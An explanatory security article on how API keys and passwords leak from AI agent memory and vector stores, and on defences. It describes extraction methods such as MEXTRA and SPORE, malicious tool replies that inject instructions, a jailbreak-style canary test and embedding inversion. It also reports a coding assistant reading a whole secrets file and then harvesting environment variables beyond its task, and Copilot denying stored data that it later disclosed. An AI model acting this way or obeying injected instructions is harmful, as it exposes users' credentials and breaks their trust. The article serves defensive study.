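# Credential leakage from AI agent memory and vector stores, and embedding sanitisation as a defence

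## How credentials get into an agent's memory

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a company's database. Many agents also keep a memory, which is text that the agent saves from earlier work and retrieves in later sessions so that users don't have to explain the same project twice. An agent also needs credentials to do anything useful with outside services. A credential, also called a secret, is a string that grants access to a service, such as a password, an access token or an API key, which a program uses to identify itself to a service it calls. If an agent saves a credential in its memory, anyone who retrieves it can use the service, because the service checks the string and not the person who sends it.

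*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) separates tool credentials, which are given to an agent deliberately, from environmental credentials, which it comes across while working. Tool credentials include API keys for third-party services, while environmental credentials include session tokens and one-time passwords in emails. A stored one-time password does little harm because it expires within minutes, but a stored API key may work for years if nobody replaces it. This section therefore focuses on API keys.

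### From a chat message to a stored record

Suppose a developer, Dana, asks a coding agent to test a payments service. The agent needs a key, so Dana pastes one into the chat: "Use demo-key-7Q4X92LM for the payments API on staging." (The key is invented.) *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) treats pasting keys into chats as common user behaviour. The key is now part of the conversation, and the model processes it like any other text.

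The agent then decides what to save. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways in which content enters long-term memory. The user may tell the agent to remember something, the agent may summarise the dialogue unprompted, it may note something it observed while working, or another agent may share a memory with it. Dana never asked the agent to remember the key, but if the agent writes its own summaries, the model chooses what to keep. It may well keep the key, since the next session on the same project will need it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes the general point that agents write to memory whatever improves their performance and have no mechanism for telling sensitive information apart from the rest. A summary of Dana's message might say only "Dana supplied the payments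 key", which is harmless, or it might copy the key itself.

Once the agent has chosen a piece of text to store, a second, usually much smaller model turns it into an embedding, or vector, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent sends the text and its embedding to a vector store, a database that keeps embeddings and finds those closest to a query. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) names key-value stores, where a program looks up an item by its exact name, as the other common arrangement. Many coding agents instead write notes to text files.

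Each entry in a vector store is a record containing text, its embedding, and metadata such as the user, date and source. The text has to be in the record or retrievable from elsewhere, because the language model that later uses the memory needs text as input and can't use the embedding alone. A credential saved to memory is therefore usually stored twice, once in plain text and once in the embedding, where it is harder to read.

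A toy store with four records is enough to show the mechanism. Dana and a colleague, Omar, share it.

| Record | Text | Embedding | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payments API key for staging: demo-key-7Q4X92LM | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | Dana, 3 March, chat |
| 2 | Password for the orders database: bluegate | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | Omar, 5 March, file read |
| 3 | The payments service times out after 30 seconds | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | Dana, 5 March, chat |
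| 4 | Dana wants release notes in plain English | (0, 0, 1) | Dana, 9 March, chat |

Each embedding in the toy vector store has three numbers. The first measures how much a text concerns logins and access, the second payments, and the third writing. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a person can't tell what any single one means.

### How the store finds a record

A week later Dana opens a new session and asks, "Which key do I use for the payments API?" The agent passes the question through the same embedding model, which gives, say, q = (0.60, 0.80, 0). The store then compares q with every embedding it holds. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

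cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. In the bottom line, ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². Dividing by the lengths means that only direction affects the result, which runs from −1 to 1, with a higher value meaning a closer match. All the vectors in the toy store have length 1, so the bottom line equals 1. Record 1 scores 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96, record 3 scores 0.94, record 2 scores 0.80, and record 4 scores 0.

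Top-k retrieval returns the k records with the highest scores. With k = 2, Dana's agent receives the payments key and the note about the timeout and passes both to the language model, which answers the question as intended.

Top-k retrieval returns the k nearest records whether or not the query needs them, so it can expose credentials nobody asked for. If k is 3, the store also returns record 2, and Omar's database password enters a conversation in which nobody mentioned databases. A different question can have the same effect. If Dana asks only how long the payments service waits before timing out, and the embedding of her question is (0, 1, 0), record 3 scores 0.96 and is the right answer. Record 1 comes second at 0.60, so with k = 2 the store returns the key as well.

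The toy example exaggerates this. In a store of several thousand records, far more records could outrank the key, and an operator can set a minimum similarity score. A minimum of 0.7 would have excluded the key from the results for the timeout question, but not Omar's password from the results for the first question. Lin and colleagues also note that some memory systems combine embedding similarity with keyword matching or a graph of linked facts. None of these choices removes the credential from the store.

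### Credentials that nobody typed into the chat

The agent got Omar's password by reading a file, not from Omar himself. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a real case of this kind, which the security company NordLayer found with its monitoring product. A quality assurance engineer had asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes, and the project's instructions directed it to an access token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords and credentials for a human resources system. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an external AI service each time. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project without that file, it fetched all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords.

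This is one incident, reported by a vendor with a product to sell, and the article does not establish that any of the passwords entered long-term memory. It does show how much secret text passes through an agent's working context during an ordinary task. An agent that saves notes on what it observes can store any of that text. The file in this incident is not unusual either. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, many agent frameworks guide developers towards keeping API keys in unencrypted environment variables.

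Users who check an agent's memory may not see everything it has stored. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, found that prompts about specific attributes recovered around 20% more stored memory than either the user-visible memory page or the general queries the platforms suggest. The audit covered personal attributes rather than API keys, but if a memory page omits some stored items, users can't rely on it to rule out a stored key.

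### How common stored credentials are

The largest body of evidence comes from files that coding agents write to disk, because developers publish many of these files by mistake and outsiders can then count them. In November 2026 Apiiro, an application security company, reported on one such file from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in settings.local.json inside the project folder. The rule can be a pattern that covers many commands or the exact command, in which case any password in the command is saved in plain text. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows an example of each. One rule allows the project's test command in any form, and the next contains a complete web request, including a dummy access token.

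Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for copies of the file and found 104,185 in 103,617 repositories, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one secret, and together they held 1,379 distinct secrets. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database: 379 were database passwords and 122 were service-role keys for Supabase, a hosted database platform. There were also 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud.

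The most widely reported figure is larger, at 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* attributes it to the settings files alone, but iTnews explains that Apiiro's count also includes older versions of the file, a shared settings file that teams commit deliberately, and saved transcripts of agent chats. The smaller total is the right one for the public version of the settings file in early November.

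Apiiro sorted the strings by format and context but did not test them, as menow.fr's *Claude Code* stresses, so some may have stopped working or never worked. One organisation that Apiiro warned confirmed that its key had been live. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports a separate count by GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets. GitGuardian examined everything developers had pushed to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including what they had since removed, and found 31,088 distinct credentials from this source in 23,276 projects. Roughly one in six of the credentials (5,343) worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and had fallen to 959 by October, and GitGuardian said it did not know why.

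Anthropic's head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, disputed how the files came to be public. Claude Code adds the file to the user's personal list of files for Git (the version-control program) to ignore, so he argued that developers must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule of exactly the form that the permission prompt writes, which is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the credentials into the files. The personal ignore list explains much of how the files then reached GitHub, because the list stays on one machine and is not copied with the project to another.

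Apiiro's count is limited evidence about agent memory, because the settings file is a configuration file with no embeddings, and the program reads it to check permissions rather than to recall facts. The count shows that a widely used agent wrote live-looking credentials to disk as a side effect of a convenience feature, and that developers did not notice. It gives no rate for vector stores, and even for the settings file the rate depends heavily on where one looks. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), Lakera, another security company, examined packages on the public registry npm in April 2026 and found credentials in 33 of 428 such files. That is about one in 13, compared with Apiiro's one in 93.

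Cybernews reports that Apiiro also found secrets in agents' memory files, chat transcripts and handoff notes, though without a separate figure for memory files. A few practitioners have read memory stores directly, including Chris Latimer, chief executive of the software company Vectorize, who checked the coding agents he was using himself. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory*, he describes API keys, credentials and sensitive documents that developers had sent to agents and that the agents had saved to long-term memory. They were stored in plain text on workstations, in cloud memory services and in text files. He expects most large companies to find leaked keys and database passwords if they look, but his evidence comes from his own tools and he gives no numbers. Memory stores are private, so outsiders cannot sample them as Apiiro sampled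 GitHub, and the companies that run them have little reason to publish what they find. It seems safe to conclude that credentials do end up in agent memory, but how often is unknown.

### Three attackers

The usefulness of a stored credential to an attacker and the value of any defence both depend on what the attacker can access. There are three cases to distinguish.

The query-only attacker can only send messages to the agent and read its replies. This might be a colleague who shares the agent, a customer talking to a support bot, or a stranger without an account who hides instructions in a document that the agent will read. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. In the toy store, a query-only attacker gets at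 most k records per question, through a language model that may paraphrase or refuse. Dana's questions can bring up Omar's password if the store pools everyone's records, but never if it filters by the user named in the metadata. Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which pooled retrieval returned other users' entries.

The database attacker can query the vector store directly, either with a stolen login or as an insider at the company that hosts it. This attacker can read all four toy records in plain words from the text column without using the embeddings, so disguising the embeddings doesn't help if the text is still stored beside them. Logins to these databases do leak. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, drawing on GitGuardian's annual report, says that leaked credentials for AI-oriented databases, particularly those supporting vector search, rose by nearly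 1,000% in a year, although it is hard to tell how many that is without the starting number. Malware on a developer's laptop gives an attacker much the same access to memory kept in local files. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised in one such malware campaign and found 33,185 unique secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine copies of each.

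The embedding-only attacker has a copy of the embeddings but no text or metadata. An attacker might get this copy from a backup of the index, or because a company gave its vectors to an analytics contractor, believing that no one could learn anything from lists of numbers. In the toy store, this attacker has (0.80, 0.60, 0) and three other embeddings. To get Dana's key, the attacker would have to reconstruct the text from its embedding, which is called embedding inversion. This is the weakest position of the three, and the only one in which the attack depends entirely on what the embeddings contain.

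The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists regurgitation, insider access to stored traces, and reconstruction among the threats to agent memory. These three threats roughly match the attackers listed above, in the same order.

### Where the defence might go

People who want to protect stored credentials disagree about which part of the pipeline to change. Some favour embedding sanitisation, in which the operator alters each embedding so that an attacker can learn less of the source text from it. Others would find the credentials and remove them from the text, using either scanners that look for known key formats or clustering, which groups nearby embeddings without predefined labels. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* argues that credentials should never reach the model, and that a vault, a separate service that holds them, should use them on the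 agent's behalf. An operator can combine these approaches, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends both scanning what an agent writes to memory and keeping its secrets in a vault.

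## Recovering a stored credential by querying

A query-only attacker can retrieve a credential without knowing its value, because a vector store compares the query with whole records. In the record "Payments API key for staging: demo-key-7Q4X92LM", most of the text is ordinary words about payments and access, which largely determine the record's embedding. A question about payments and access therefore matches the record, and the store returns all of it, including the key.

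### Asking the toy store for a key

Suppose Priya, a contractor, shares the agent with Dana and Omar, and the store pools everyone's records. She knows only that the company takes payments online, so she asks for the billing token for the payment service. Her question shares almost no words with record 1, so a search for exact words might miss it. But an embedding model gives "billing token" and "payments API key" similar embeddings because their meanings are close. If the question's embedding is (0.69, 0.72, 0), record 1 scores 0.69 × 0.80 + 0.72 × 0.60 = 0.98, ahead of the timeout note at 0.88 and Omar's password at 0.86. With k = 2, the language model receives Dana's key and the timeout note, so a helpful answer to Priya's question will contain the key.

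Priya doesn't need to know about the payments service. A general question about logins might have the embedding (1, 0, 0), which retrieves Omar's password with a similarity of 0.96 and Dana's key with a similarity of 0.80. That one question returns both credentials, including one for a database she didn't know existed.

| Priya's query | Embedding | Record 1 (key) | Record 2 (password) | Record 3 (timeout) | Record 4 (release notes) | Returned when k = 2 |
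|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing token for the payment service | (0.69, 0.72, 0) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0 | 1 and 3 |
| Logins in general | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 | 2 and 1 |
| Logins, plus an instruction to copy out the results | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 4 and 2 |

After retrieving a record, an attacker must still get the language model to reproduce it, because the model may paraphrase the record or refuse to reveal it. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, study systems in which a language model answers from text retrieved for it, as an agent does with its memory. They divide an extraction query into an information part, which steers the search towards the content the attacker wants, and a command part, which tells the model to reproduce whatever the search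 returns.

The command can spoil the search because the embedding model encodes both parts as one text. In the last row of the table, the instruction to copy out text is about writing, so it pulls Priya's query towards the record on release notes. That record now ranks first, and Dana's key drops out of the top two.

An attacker can often get a credential without telling the model to copy stored text, because a key is short and can be the natural answer to an ordinary question. Getting a patient's full medical history requires making the model copy a long passage, which is an unusual request.

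This also makes credentials awkward to protect with the four defences that Qi and colleagues include in their benchmark. The first sets a minimum similarity score, which removes results for the strange, unfocused queries that some attacks use, but Priya's first query scores 0.98. The second has the model summarise the retrieved records, keeping only what it needs to answer the question, which in Priya's case is the key. The third uses a language model to classify each query as malicious or harmless and blocks malicious ones before the search. Dana's question about which key to use is almost the same as Priya's, so a classifier that looks only at the wording would have to block both or neither. In the fourth, the operator uses the system prompt to tell the model not to disclose private details from retrieved text. This is the only defence of the four that addresses the credential itself, but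 it works only if the model follows the instruction.

### How much of a memory an outsider can extract

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an attacker could extract from an agent's memory just by sending it messages. The attack, MEXTRA, targets past user requests, which some agents save and later retrieve as worked examples. The paper tests it on two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with 200 records in memory. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions by writing code that searches health records, and RAP shops on a simulated website.

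An agent may not answer in text. RAP, for example, outputs actions on a web page, such as typing into a search box, so telling it to print its memory doesn't work. MEXTRA's queries therefore specify both the part of the model's input that the attacker wants and a place to put it that the agent's normal work allows, such as the search box. A second language model wrote 30 variations of the query for each agent.

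With those 30 queries, the researchers recovered 50 of the 200 records from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP. When the queries didn't specify where to put the output, the totals fell to 36 and 6. The researchers gave each query up to three attempts, so a real attacker might have to send more than 30 messages to recover as many records.

Both agents disclosed nearly all the records they retrieved during the attack. EHRAgent disclosed 50 of 55 different records, and RAP disclosed 26 of 27. Repetition in the search results limited the totals. EHRAgent retrieves four records per query, so 30 queries could have retrieved 120 different records, but many returned the same ones.

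The similarity measure had a large effect on this repetition. RAP ranks records by cosine similarity, as the toy store does. EHRAgent uses edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, which depends on wording and length but not on meaning. The researchers modified both agents to compare the two measures and varied the number of stored records from 50 to 500. The table shows how many records 30 queries recovered, with the share of the memory in brackets. The cosine rows use the small embedding model that came with RAP.

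| Agent and similarity measure | 50 records | 200 records | 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, edit distance | 31 (62%) | 50 (25%) | 59 (12%) |
| EHRAgent, cosine similarity | 14 (28%) | 20 (10%) | 24 (5%) |
| RAP, edit distance | 23 (46%) | 46 (23%) | 63 (13%) |
| RAP, cosine similarity | 18 (36%) | 26 (13%) | 34 (7%) |

Edit distance leaked more at every size, probably because 30 rewordings of one request differ in length and spelling but not in meaning. Cosine similarity still gives a store little protection, because an attacker who has worked out which measure the agent uses can add a different topic word to each query. With 50 such queries, RAP retrieved 84 different records under cosine similarity, up from 35, although the model disclosed them less reliably because of the added words.

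Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger memory carries a higher risk, because the number of records they recovered generally grew with its size. But the share they recovered fell steeply as the memory grew, and the share matters more to someone worried about one particular key. In a memory of 500 records with cosine similarity, a randomly chosen record had a 5% to 7% chance of being recovered. A credential is not a random target for Priya, because she asks only about logins, while MEXTRA tries to collect as many records as it can on any subject. The size of the store should affect a query like hers only through the number of other records that score higher than the key.

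Raising k from 1 to 5 increased the number of records recovered from both agents. On RAP, the gains shrank once k reached 4 because the model began to leave out some of the retrieved records. An operator could reduce the leak by choosing a small k, but the agent would then have fewer past examples to work from.

EHRAgent's memory held clinicians' questions about patients, and RAP's memory held shopping requests. Neither contained API keys. Both agents also pooled all users' records. The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation because many commercial systems keep each user's records separate.

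### Recovering planted tokens word for word

A key must be recovered exactly to work, whereas a medical question is still leaked if the model rewords it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the risk to credentials in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, because they counted a secret as recovered only if the agent reproduced it exactly. They used canaries, which are fake secrets planted so that their later appearance proves a leak. Each canary appeared in a sentence that presented it as the user's private session token. There were about 5.6 billion possible values, so an agent that produced the right one had almost certainly read it in memory.

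The researchers planted three canaries in each of 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term memory in chat assistants. They then queried the agent directly, by asking for the secret; indirectly, by asking what it remembered about the user; and with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round the model's restrictions, written as a developer's debugging request.

They also varied what the agent stored. In the raw setting, it kept the user's messages as written. In the key-fact setting, it kept only important personal facts. In the strictest setting, it kept one sentence per session. The table shows the share of canaries recovered on a subset of 100 histories that all three models processed, first from raw memory and then from key facts.

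| Model | Direct question | Indirect question | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% → 28% | 49% → 28% | 56% → 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66% → 30% | 49% → 30% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% → 21% | 49% → 21% | 0% → 3% |

Asking directly for the credential worked best against raw memory. GPT-4o-mini never revealed a canary in response to the jailbreak, which suggests that its safety training covers that form of request, but it answered the direct question two times in three. A test that used only jailbreaks would have missed this leak. All three models are small, and newer ones may refuse more often, but refusing to return a token on request would also inconvenience the user who stored it.

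*FORGETMENOT* found a similar pattern for personal attributes in commercial agents. After ordinary conversations, direct questions about a specific attribute retrieved the correct value 21.3% of the time on average across five agents, compared with 14.0% for adversarial prompts, which used urgency, invented scenarios or similar pressure. In one exception, Copilot denied having stored a user's birth date when asked directly, then disclosed it in response to an adversarial prompt.

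In raw memory, an attacker recovered more canaries as the number of records retrieved (k) increased. On Gemma, across all 500 histories, recovery rose from 47% with k = 1 to 83% with k = 3 and 90% with k = 6. The agent's ability to answer legitimate questions about the user also rose, from 46% to 66%. Chen and colleagues found no setting of k that gave the user good recall without also helping the attacker.

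Storing key facts did much better. Averaged over the three values of k, it cut recovery from 73% to 29% on Gemma and from 70% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini, while ordinary recall fell by only about five percentage points. The benefit of storing a single sentence per session depended heavily on the model. Recovery fell to 2% on GPT-4o-mini and 8% on Llama but was still 27% on Gemma.

After summarisation, increasing k made almost no difference to recovery on LongMemEval. If a summary has dropped the canary, retrieving more summaries won't bring it back. But these histories are short, with at most six chunks of summarised text each, so k = 6 already returns everything. The researchers repeated the test on LoCoMo, whose histories have 19 to 32 sessions. Recovery from key facts rose from 20% to 34% as k increased, then levelled off. Recovery from raw memory reached about 93%.

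Relying on a summary to remove a real key would be risky. The researchers put each canary in a randomly chosen message, where it was usually unrelated to the conversation, so a model summarising the main facts would be likely to drop it. Dana's key is the point of her message, so a summariser is more likely to keep it. If it does, the 28% or 29% figure is too low for credentials like hers. If the summariser drops the key, Dana has to supply it again. Chen and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem on Gemma, where recall of useful facts that depend on an exact string fell from about 40% with raw memory to 32% with one-sentence summaries, while recall of facts that a model can paraphrase hardly changed.

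### Whether separate memories are enough

The obvious defence against Priya is to filter the store by user, so that her queries return only her own records. This would have stopped the MEXTRA attack as Wang and colleagues tested it.

The filter doesn't help if the attacker can get the victim's own agent to run the search. *FORGETMENOT* showed that adversarial prompts could make Gemini send an email containing details from the user's memory. The emails disclosed the targeted attribute 31.9% of the time, though it appeared nowhere in the current conversation. An attacker could hide such a prompt in a web page or document. This result applies only to Gemini, because the other four agents did not complete the email task on their own.

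Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, tested the idea more thoroughly, with a malicious tool in place of a malicious user. The tool might be a weather service that the agent calls over the internet. Many agents treat a tool's reply as new input and automatically search memory for similar records, so the owner of the service can influence what the agent retrieves. Because the search runs in the victim's account, the filter lets all of the victim's records through. The agent may then include the retrieved records in its next request to the tool, which delivers them to the attacker.

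A simple version of this attack has the problem shown in the last row of Priya's table, because a reply that contains both a topic and an instruction steers the search badly. The researchers' method, SPORE, sends the instruction only once. The instruction stays in the agent's short-term memory, the record of the current conversation, so later replies can contain only topics. SPORE chooses each new topic to be unlike the records it has already collected. It can also leave text in the agent's memory that restarts the extraction later without the user having to call the tool again.

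In the main experiments, an agent running on GPT-5-mini had 200 records of medical conversations in memory and retrieved three at a time. When users called the tool 200 times, which the researchers treat as unlimited access, SPORE recovered 80.0% of the records. The best of the earlier methods they adapted for comparison recovered 30.0%, and MEXTRA's way of choosing queries recovered 3.0%. Raising the number of records retrieved at a time (k) from 2 to 6 increased SPORE's recovery rate from about 60% to 90.5%.

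Two hundred calls to one tool is a lot, so the results with fewer calls are more representative of ordinary use. SPORE recovered 47.0% of the records with 20 calls, each followed by unrelated questions in the same conversation, and 14.0% with one call. When the attack stored its restarting text in long-term memory, it recovered 76.5% after a single call followed by 200 routine questions in new conversations. Those questions were close in subject to the stored text, which made the agent likely to retrieve it, but the attack still recovered 42.0% when the questions had little similarity to the text.

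The researchers also tried the attack on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for building agents, using the memory product Mem0 and their own test data. Recovery ranged from 29.5% to 67.5%. These experiments again involved no credentials, but the similarity between each recovered text and the original suggests how well exact strings would survive. It was essentially perfect when the agent stored conversations unchanged, but fell to 0.82 with a memory system that summarises and filters its records. At that level, a recovered medical conversation is still a serious leak, but a key would often be missing or damaged, much as in the tests with canaries.

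Two defences reduced the leak. A second language model that checked the tool's replies for hidden instructions cut it from 80.0% to 54.0%, and a system prompt that forbade sending out private data cut it to 32.5%. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker can get past both by rewording the instructions until some version works. They recommend that the platform classify records by sensitivity and give each tool access only to the classes it needs. A weather service would then receive no record marked as a credential, whatever instructions its replies contained. They did not test this proposal, which depends on first identifying the records that contain credentials.

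The attack works only if somebody has connected the malicious tool and the agent automatically searches its memory when the tool replies. The results may not apply to an agent that searches only when the model requests it. Within those limits, the experiments show fairly clearly that keeping users' memories separate stops other users from retrieving a stored key, but doesn't protect the key from tools its owner has connected. Separating memories should still be standard practice.

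### Databases open to the internet

The attacks described so far all go through a language model. An attacker can also query a vector database directly, sometimes without a stolen login. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found several vector databases, on different platforms and cloud providers, that anyone on the internet could query without authentication. NHIMG, a group that publishes on the security of machine credentials, summarised the findings in May 2026.

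The databases held source text beside the embeddings, as agent memories do. Orca Security reports finding cloud access keys, API tokens and passwords in plain text, along with medical records, national identity numbers and facial recognition data. One database contained a company's customer support tickets. Customers had sent the support team passwords so it could investigate their problems, and the company had indexed the tickets without removing the passwords. Orca's researchers used passwords from the tickets to log in to customers' accounts on other platforms.

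Credentials are much easier to steal from an open database than through an agent. There is no model to refuse or paraphrase, and the attacker sets k, the number of results each query returns. A script can then pick out the strings that look like keys. Semantic search also finds tickets in which someone wrote "here is how to get in" without using the word "password". The attacker can usually list all the contents without searching.

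Orca attributes the exposure mostly to default settings. Many vector databases began as tools for developers to experiment with on their own machines and come with authentication turned off. A team that moves a prototype to a cloud server with a public address may never turn authentication on. Orca compares this with 2017, when tens of thousands of MongoDB databases were found open to the internet for much the same reasons.

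The report gives no count of exposed databases or of those containing credentials, so nobody can work out a rate from it. Orca also sells a product that detects such databases. Still, the support-ticket case is direct evidence that outsiders retrieved working credentials from a vector store and used them, which the laboratory studies could only approximate with canaries and medical conversations. None of the tickets came from an agent's memory, but a memory that saves users' messages would collect the same kind of text.

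Orca's first recommendations are to turn on authentication and to put the database on a private network. Both take little effort, and together they prevent strangers from querying the database directly. They don't stop a colleague such as Priya or a malicious tool from retrieving credentials through the agent, which has permission to search the store. Orca also advises removing credentials from documents before indexing them, which would have protected the customers' passwords even with the database open.

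## Whether a credential can be rebuilt from its embedding

An attacker who has only the embedding would have to invert it to get Dana's key. Inversion works well on short English sentences, and researchers have used it to recover some real passwords. Nobody appears to have published a test on API keys, so we have to judge whether inversion could recover one from indirect evidence and arithmetic.

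### Guess, embed, compare, correct

An attacker can't run an embedding model in reverse, but can embed any text and see how close the result is to the stolen embedding. This requires access to the model that produced the stolen embedding, but many companies use the same few commercial models, which anyone can query for a small fee. The length of the embedding helps identify the model. For example, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers, while Mistral's mistral-embed produces 1,024.

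If φ is the embedding model and e is the stolen embedding, the attacker wants the text x̂ whose own embedding is most similar to e:

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e), over all possible texts x

There are too many possible texts to recover one from its embedding by trying them all. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, which starts from an informed guess and improves it. Researchers still build on this method.

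The attacker first trains two language models, an inverter and a corrector. The inverter learns to produce a text from its embedding, using millions of public texts that the attacker has embedded. The corrector learns to repair the inverter's mistakes. It takes the target embedding, the guessed text, the guess's embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and produces a better guess. This preparation is affordable, as Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding five million texts at $35 in 2023, and their slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors.

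The attack is a loop. The inverter guesses the text, the attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the target embedding, and the corrector rewrites the guess for the next round. In the toy store, the attacker has the embedding of record 1, (0.80, 0.60, 0). Suppose the first guess is "The payments service needs a login", with the embedding (0.60, 0.80, 0). The similarity is 0.96. The difference, (0.20, −0.20, 0), shows that the real text is more about access and less about payments than the guess, so the corrector tries "API key for payments". If the embedding of that text is (0.80, 0.60, 0), the similarity is 1 and the loop stops, even though the text doesn't contain the key.

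The toy attack fails because Dana's key has the same three-number embedding as any other payments key. Inversion can recover a key exactly only if changing the key changes the embedding. In an embedding of hundreds or thousands of numbers, it probably does, though perhaps only slightly. Morris and colleagues found no evidence that different texts sharing an embedding caused problems in their tests, and they treat a similarity of exactly 1 as confirmation that a guess is right. But their test texts were mostly prose, not pairs of records whose keys differ by one character.

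In one example, the loop had to recover a sentence about a German glass artist that gave his date and place of birth. The first guess had the right name but the wrong date and town, and scored 0.85. The second had the right year but still the wrong day and town, and scored 0.99. The third lacked only a comma and also scored 0.99, and the fourth was exact. A wrong birthplace barely affected the similarity because most of the sentence was already right, but a key consists entirely of details like the birthplace.

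Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. (A token here is a word or part of a word, not an access token.) The passages were embedded with GTR-base, a freely available model, and vec2text used 50 rounds of correction and a search that kept several guesses at once. Most of the success came from re-embedding each guess. In a simpler version without the search, the corrector reached 52% when it received the embedding of its latest guess and 4% when it didn't. Longer passages were much harder to recover. On embeddings from text-embedding-ada-002, an older OpenAI model, exact recovery fell from 61% at about 32 tokens to 8% at about 81.

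### What later attacks no longer need

A vec2text attacker has to train a new inverter and corrector for every embedding model. Zero-shot inversion, a method from 2025, avoids this training. A general-purpose language model proposes pieces of text, and the attacker embeds them, keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one and extends them. The attacker still needs the stolen embedding and query access to the embedding model. The method is designed to recover a document's confidential information rather than its exact wording, which makes it inadequate for keys because they must be recovered exactly.

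*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a successor, Zero2Text, that also needs no training in advance. A language model writes candidate sentences, which the attacker embeds with their own model. A linear conversion, updated during the attack, translates these embeddings into the victim's format so that the attacker can score the candidates. *ALGEN* (2025) keeps the training but reduces the data needed. It reports that earlier attacks required between 100,000 and 5 million samples, and instead uses a small leaked sample to align the victim's embeddings with the attacker's.

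An attacker doesn't always need to query the embedding model during the attack either. The method in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) queries the model only to create training data, so a limit on the number of queries doesn't slow the attack. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024) used no queries at all in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*. They assumed that the attacker had obtained some of the victim's texts with their embeddings (8,000 pairs in the main tests), and trained a stand-in for the victim's model on these pairs. The attack revealed a patient's age, sex or disease with 80% to 99% accuracy. It reconstructed the wording poorly, with an overlap score of at most 0.22 out of 1, so it would be unlikely to recover a key.

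According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, every reconstruction attack it reviews requires either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. A company that runs a private embedding model and loses only the vectors is therefore much safer than one that uses a popular commercial model. Most of the newer inversion methods need fewer resources or are easier to set up, so more people could attempt an attack, but this doesn't by itself make the recovered text more exact.

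### Passwords

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the vec2text experiments and added one on passwords, which is the closest published test to credentials. Seputis and Langerak took 1,000 passwords at each of three strengths from a 2015 leak at a web hosting company, embedded each password alone, and ran the two inverters that Morris and colleagues had released. The table shows how many passwords each inverter recovered exactly.

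| Strength | Example | Average length in tokens | OpenAI's ada-002 | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | mafia4 | 3.5 | 36% | 0% |
| Medium | huevos1998 | 4.6 | 22% | 0% |
| Hard | 5V7bWkzQxNAPVBzI | 11.2 | 4% | 0% |

Omar's password, "bluegate", is two common words, so it is much like the passwords in the easy group. An inverter that had never been trained on passwords recovered more than a third of that group in full. Seputis and Langerak reasonably take this as a warning about embeddings of login details.

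The 4% recovery rate for hard passwords is more difficult to interpret because the paper doesn't break it down by type of password. One of its two examples of a hard password, "Nijiclanevolutionteam4", is long but built largely from words, while the other looks random. If the 40 or so recovered passwords were all built largely from words, the rate for random strings could be close to zero.

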